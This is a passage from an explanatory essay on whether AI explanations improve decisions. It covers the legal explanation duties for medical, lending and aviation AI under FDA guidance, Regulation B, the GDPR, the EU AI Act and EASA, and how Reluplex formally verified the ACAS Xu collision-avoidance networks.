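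They illustrate this with a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. In their scoring, a biopsy earns 1 point if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and no biopsy earns a fixed amount, here 0.5. Of 100 invented patients, 40 are ill. A model rates 50 patients as high risk, and 35 of these are ill. But ten of the 50 have a chest drain, which the model mistakes for a sign of disease, and only one of those ten is ill. The drain is visible on the X-ray, and a heat map highlights it.

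| What the doctor does | Biopsies | Ill patients biopsied | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders no biopsies | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Follows the model's prediction | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| Uses the X-ray perfectly and skips the ten with drains | 40 | 34 | 64 |
| Sees the heat map and skips five healthy patients with drains | 45 | 35 | 62.5 |
| Does the same, but also loses faith in the model and skips six ill patients | 39 | 29 | 59.5 |

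A doctor who would otherwise follow the prediction can gain at most 4 points from any explanation. The same accurate heat map adds 2.5 points in the fourth row and subtracts 0.5 in the last row. If the doctor notices drains without help, the score is already 64 and the heat map adds nothing. These values depend on the scoring. A hospital that counted a missed illness as a disaster would penalise the last row much more heavily.

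A hospital can estimate the first two quantities before it buys an explanation tool, by comparing its doctors' unaided decisions with the best decisions the data allow. It can measure the third only by giving the explanation to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their results with those of the other doctors.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without explanations. Heat maps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. But heat maps of randomly chosen words raised it by 7, so much of the benefit may not have come from what the explanations showed. In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that people's own judgements had missed, and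 accuracy changed by between a 2-point loss and a 1-point gain. Guo and colleagues also cite a large meta-analysis that found no significant improvement in decisions when explanations were added.

### Developers, operators and the people affected

Most of these experiments studied operators, the people who see a model's output and make the decision, but the participants were usually stand-ins. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and only five of the 37 people in the Shapley study were professional fraud analysts. The study by Jabbour and colleagues is the main exception. Data on novices can't show whether experienced operators would ignore details that overwhelm a novice or trust a familiar system too readily.

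Developers have more time than operators and a different task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acted as developers when they designed the unusual apartments. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and invented an apartment that would expose the fault. Their participants had the same formula but missed the fault because they were trying to price an apartment. The experts who found the asthma rule were also examining a model, not treating a patient. The experiments on operators therefore don't undermine the case for using readable models to debug.

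Neither of two further studies establishes that transparency helps people find a model's faults. Guo and colleagues tested whether a developer could tell from sparse autoencoder features if a model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing five features raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, but an LLM took the place of the human developer. The study of Steerling-8B's labels used human participants, but it asked them whether names fitted lists of words and did not test whether they could find a fault.

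None of the experiments studied people who were the subject of a decision. The closest task asked participants to change one input to reverse the AI's output, since a refused borrower might want to know what to change. Participants found this harder than predicting the output. Their tasks were about wine and mushrooms, and they could change any input with a slider, whereas a borrower can pay off a debt but can't change their age. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner with the mistaken COMPAS form, had to decide whether and how to challenge an answer on it. An experiment on people in his position would give them forms with errors and measure how many errors they found and how often they could show that an error had changed the result.

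## What law and safety engineering require in high-stakes use

When a bank refuses a loan or a hospital sends a patient home, the borrower or patient rarely gets to examine the model involved. What they can find out depends largely on what the law requires the bank or hospital to tell them. Depending on the rule, the main US and EU rules on medical software, lending and aviation require an organisation to give reasons for an individual decision, supply instructions for use, or show that its system performs well in tests. They don't require a model that people can read from start to finish.

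### Whether a doctor can review a recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. Since 2016, the law has made an exception for some software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exception. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

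Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or patterns of repeated measurements, such as a heart trace. It must work with the kind of medical information that doctors discuss with each other. It must support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

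To meet the last criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, how the developers built and validated it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should include the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. Developers may use machine learning and keep the model proprietary. FDA therefore wants doctors to have enough information to judge a recommendation, which is a lower standard than requiring a readable model.

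One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarised its performance. The software fails the last criterion because a doctor can't tell which facts it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A post hoc method could in principle solve the third problem by supplying a faithful list of the main variables.

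A readable model can fail the same criterion if the decision is urgent. FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. According to National Law Review, earlier guidance treated urgency mainly as a failure of the criterion on supporting decisions, while the 2026 version considers it under independent review. FDA classes software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's information and raises an alarm. An alarm based on the three qSOFA signs would presumably be a device too, even though a nurse can check the sum in seconds.

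The time frame of a prediction can matter more than the type of model. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it.

Once software counts as a device, its maker may need clearance or approval before selling it, and regulation then focuses on safety and effectiveness. This is close to Alex John London's argument for relying on careful testing.

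LLMs also have difficulty qualifying for the exception because FDA expects recommendations to rest on sources the medical community accepts, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. An LLM might satisfy this by retrieving a named guideline and showing how the patient meets its criteria, but if it answered from what it learned in training, it could not show where its recommendation came from.

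### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders have a more direct duty to explain individual decisions. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to tell a consumer that it has refused a completed application. It must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't satisfy this duty by saying that the applicant's score was too low.

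CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, requires the reasons in a lender's notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even if its relevance is unclear, so if the age of the applicant's car lowered the score enough, the notice has to mention it. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

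Regulation B therefore requires lenders to give a faithful reason for each decision, but not to use a readable model. The reason has to be exact. In an example from ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a steady job and a strong credit score because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue. The journal advised against giving "insufficient income" as the reason, since the applicant currently earned enough, and against "immigration status", since that wasn't the actual reason. It suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". An LLM asked to draft the notice could easily give one of the wrong reasons, because both sound plausible.

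The commentary describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people whose total was at or just above the pass mark. In an invented case with a pass mark of 105, the comparison might be:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payments | 10 | 35 | 25 |
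| Debt relative to income | 20 | 32 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 22 | None |
| Total | 70 | 107 | |

The lender would list missed payments first and debt second. The other method uses the average for all applicants, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give different reasons.

Both methods suit a model that scores each factor separately, such as an additive model. In a neural network, the effect of debt may depend on everything else in the application. A lender could use Shapley values, but the results depend on which variant it chooses. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but it is less clear how a lender would show that similarity for a network with no factor scores to compare.

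The bureau's interpretation of these duties has changed. In May 2025 it withdrew a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms and a later one on sample forms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation still requires specific reasons. The bureau also amended Regulation B in 2026, but GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) does not list refusal notices among the changes. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the amendment eliminated the "effects test" from 21 July 2026. Under that test, a lending policy could count as discriminatory because of its results, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Under this regulation, a lender may therefore have to name the factor behind a refusal without having to justify that factor's uneven effect on different groups.

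### A refused phone contract in Austria

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a similar question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, after Dun & Bradstreet's automated check found her credit inadequate. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, and her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

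The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided that CK, the subject of an automated credit assessment, could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted from the judgment in datenschutz notizen). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

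The company doesn't have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court considered a complex formula alone inadequate because the person affected might not understand it. It suggested that a company could explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. For example, if a short address history had lowered CK's score, the company could tell her what her score would have been with a longer one.

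This explanation also covers a single decision, but it has to be more informative than the reasons Regulation B requires. A phrase such as "length of residence" probably wouldn't be enough for CK to understand how the company used her data. With a small additive model, the company could read the fuller explanation directly from the model. With an opaque model, it could rerun the case with different data, but it would have to choose which changes to try.

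Companies can't refuse to provide the information just by calling it a trade secret. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), they must take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. In a dispute like Glenn Rodríguez's, a similar procedure could let a judge find out how much one answer affected the COMPAS score without making the formula public.

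The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. But the duty to explain can still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow a tool's advice might have to give its patients an explanation.

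### Instructions, oversight and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems that apply even before anyone disputes a decision. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Others are high-risk because they are certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, or are used in them for safety. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

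Article 13 of the Act requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help to explain an output. The words "where applicable" seem to allow systems without such features, so Article 13 mainly requires good instructions for use.

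Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or stop the system. The article doesn't require a readable model or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The apartment experiments suggest that people who can override a system may not do so when they should.

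Article 86 lets people request an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an AI system, if the system is one of most kinds listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty requires a reason for the individual decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

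Under Article 86, the hospital or bank must provide the explanation, not the developer. A hospital that buys an opaque tool therefore needs to find out in advance whether the developer can supply reliable reasons for its outputs. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products. A patient might therefore have a right to an explanation when a hospital uses a triage tool but not, under this article, when it uses software that reads a scan.

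### Explanations for pilots and accident investigators

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. Its detail and timing must suit the person receiving it. The paper gives guidance to developers and isn't law.

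EASA distinguishes explanations needed during operation from those needed in development or after an event. A pilot may have only seconds to act, so a short reason for a warning might be enough. Engineers and certification staff can examine a system for months, and accident investigators need recorded data that lets them reconstruct what it did.

EASA also sorts AI systems into three levels of automation. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems are highly autonomous. The level affects how much explanation a user needs. A system that shares decisions with a pilot has to explain more during a flight than one that only improves a display. For each output, the developer has to work out whether the user needs an explanation and how detailed it should be.

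EASA therefore calls for explanations suited to each audience, but it doesn't require a readable model. It also doesn't accept explanations in place of testing, so developers still have to show that the system performs as intended in the conditions they designed it for.

### Proving a property of an opaque network

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification to prove that an opaque model will never make a particular mistake. A well-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original design looked up advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

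Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights, far too many for a person to work through.

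Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked several properties of these networks. One was that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network should not advise "clear of conflict". They defined the situation as a region $R$ of possible inputs. The other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and heading almost directly towards the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the other aircraft's is at least 960. The property is

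$$\text{for every } x \in R: \quad \min_{a \neq \mathrm{clear}} s_a(x) < s_{\mathrm{clear}}(x)$$

where $s_a(x)$ is the score for advice $a$. In words, at least one of the turns must always have a lower score than "clear of conflict".

Verification software can prove that a network follows a rule throughout a region of inputs by searching for any input there that breaks it and finding none. Testing a million situations couldn't prove this, because an untested one between them might break the rule. Each neuron returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once the software has settled which case applies to every neuron, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can determine whether any input breaks the rule.

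A tiny network shows how the proof works. Suppose $x$ lies between 2 and 4, and the output is

$$y = \max(0, x-1) - \max(0, x-3)$$

The first neuron is always positive. If $x$ is at most 3, the second is zero and $y = x - 1$, which is at most 2. If $x$ is above 3, then $y = (x-1) - (x-3) = 2$. These two cases prove that $y$ never exceeds 2, even though $x$ can take infinitely many values.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons and so up to $2^{300}$ combinations of cases, or about $10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of this work by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. It proved the property for all 42 networks tested. A different property applies when the previous advice was a weak left turn and the other aircraft is at a very different altitude. The network should then keep that advice or change it to "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample in one network,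 which gave other advice for some of these inputs.

This kind of proof is stronger than any test result, but it covers only the property the engineers wrote down. That property rules out the advice "clear of conflict", but it would still hold if the network advised a turn in the wrong direction. It doesn't apply to an aircraft 2,000 feet away. At the speeds in the property, the two aircraft would cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so advice given at that distance could do little to prevent a collision. The proof also assumes that the sensors are accurate, leaves out small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, and doesn't cover the outcome of a series of turns. It doesn't explain why the network advises one turn over another.

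The method also depends on named, numerical inputs. "Between 1,500 and 1,800 feet" is easy to write as a condition, but nobody can define every possible doctor's note about a deteriorating patient this way. An LLM is also much larger, with billions of weights, while an ACAS Xu network has thousands. Formal verification can therefore realistically check some small opaque networks, but not an LLM's general medical advice.

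### Applying the requirements to a hospital admission tool

Suppose a company sells a tool in the US and the EU that advises emergency doctors on whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. The tool could be an additive model with 46 named inputs, a language model like Steerling-8B that processes the patient's notes through named concepts, or an ordinary LLM that processes the notes and generates advice.

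The FDA would probably regulate all three versions as devices. It counts a tool that predicts hospital stays for heart failure as a device, along with one that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient, partly because both support urgent decisions. In the EU, the tool would probably count as an emergency triage system under Annex III. The lending and aviation standards wouldn't legally apply, but the hospital could adopt them, so the table includes them for comparison.

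| Requirement | Evidence that would meet it | Additive model | Concept-based language model | Ordinary LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: a safe and effective device | Results on new patients, checked against what happened to them | Yes, if it performs well | Yes, if it performs well | Yes, if it performs well |
| FDA: independent review (for exemption) | Inputs, sources, validation and main variables, with time to review them | Has the information, but urgency probably rules out exemption | Partly: lists concepts, but not how the notes led to them | Partly: can cite notes and guidelines, but they may not have determined the advice |
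| AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | Accuracy, known risks and guidance on interpreting the output | Yes | Yes, after broad testing | Yes, but limits are hard to state for free text |
| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | A trial in which staff detect and override wrong advice | Possible, but the trial must show it | Possible, but the trial must show it | Possible, but the trial must show it |
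| AI Act, Article 86: explanation to the patient | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision, in everyday words | Yes, if staff translate the main terms | Partly: a concept may be only a topic | Only if tests support the stated reasons |
| GDPR, if doctors rely heavily on the tool | The procedure actually applied, and how different data would change the result | Yes | Partly, by rerunning the case | Partly, by rerunning the case |
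| US credit standard, adopted voluntarily | The principal factors actually scored | Yes | Partly: unnamed concepts may matter | No reliable general method |
| EASA standard, adopted voluntarily | Explanations suited to clinicians, engineers and investigators, with records | Yes | Partly | Partly: records of inputs and outputs, but no full account of the computation |
| Formal proof, adopted voluntarily | Proof that asthma never lowers the predicted risk | Yes, if the property is true | Not for the whole model | No |

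The first row doesn't favour any design, since all three would have to perform well on the same patients. Before replacing an opaque tool with the additive model, the company could run a non-inferiority test, because meeting the other requirements would not make up for missing more patients who need a hospital bed.

The additive model does best where the hospital has to give a reason for one decision, because its terms are the factors it used to compute the score. But as with the qSOFA score, the hospital has to check the values entered, especially if an LLM extracts them from the notes.

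The formal proof is also simple for the additive model. An engineer would check the asthma score and any pair terms that include asthma to confirm that changing "no asthma" to "asthma" never lowers the total. The original pneumonia model would fail this check. A repaired version could pass, but the proof wouldn't show that the new asthma score was the right size.

Without that repair, the hospital could accurately tell a patient with asthma that the tool recommended sending her home because her asthma had lowered her predicted risk. This could satisfy the duty to explain, but the advice would still be bad, and she would be in danger unless she or her doctor knew enough to object.
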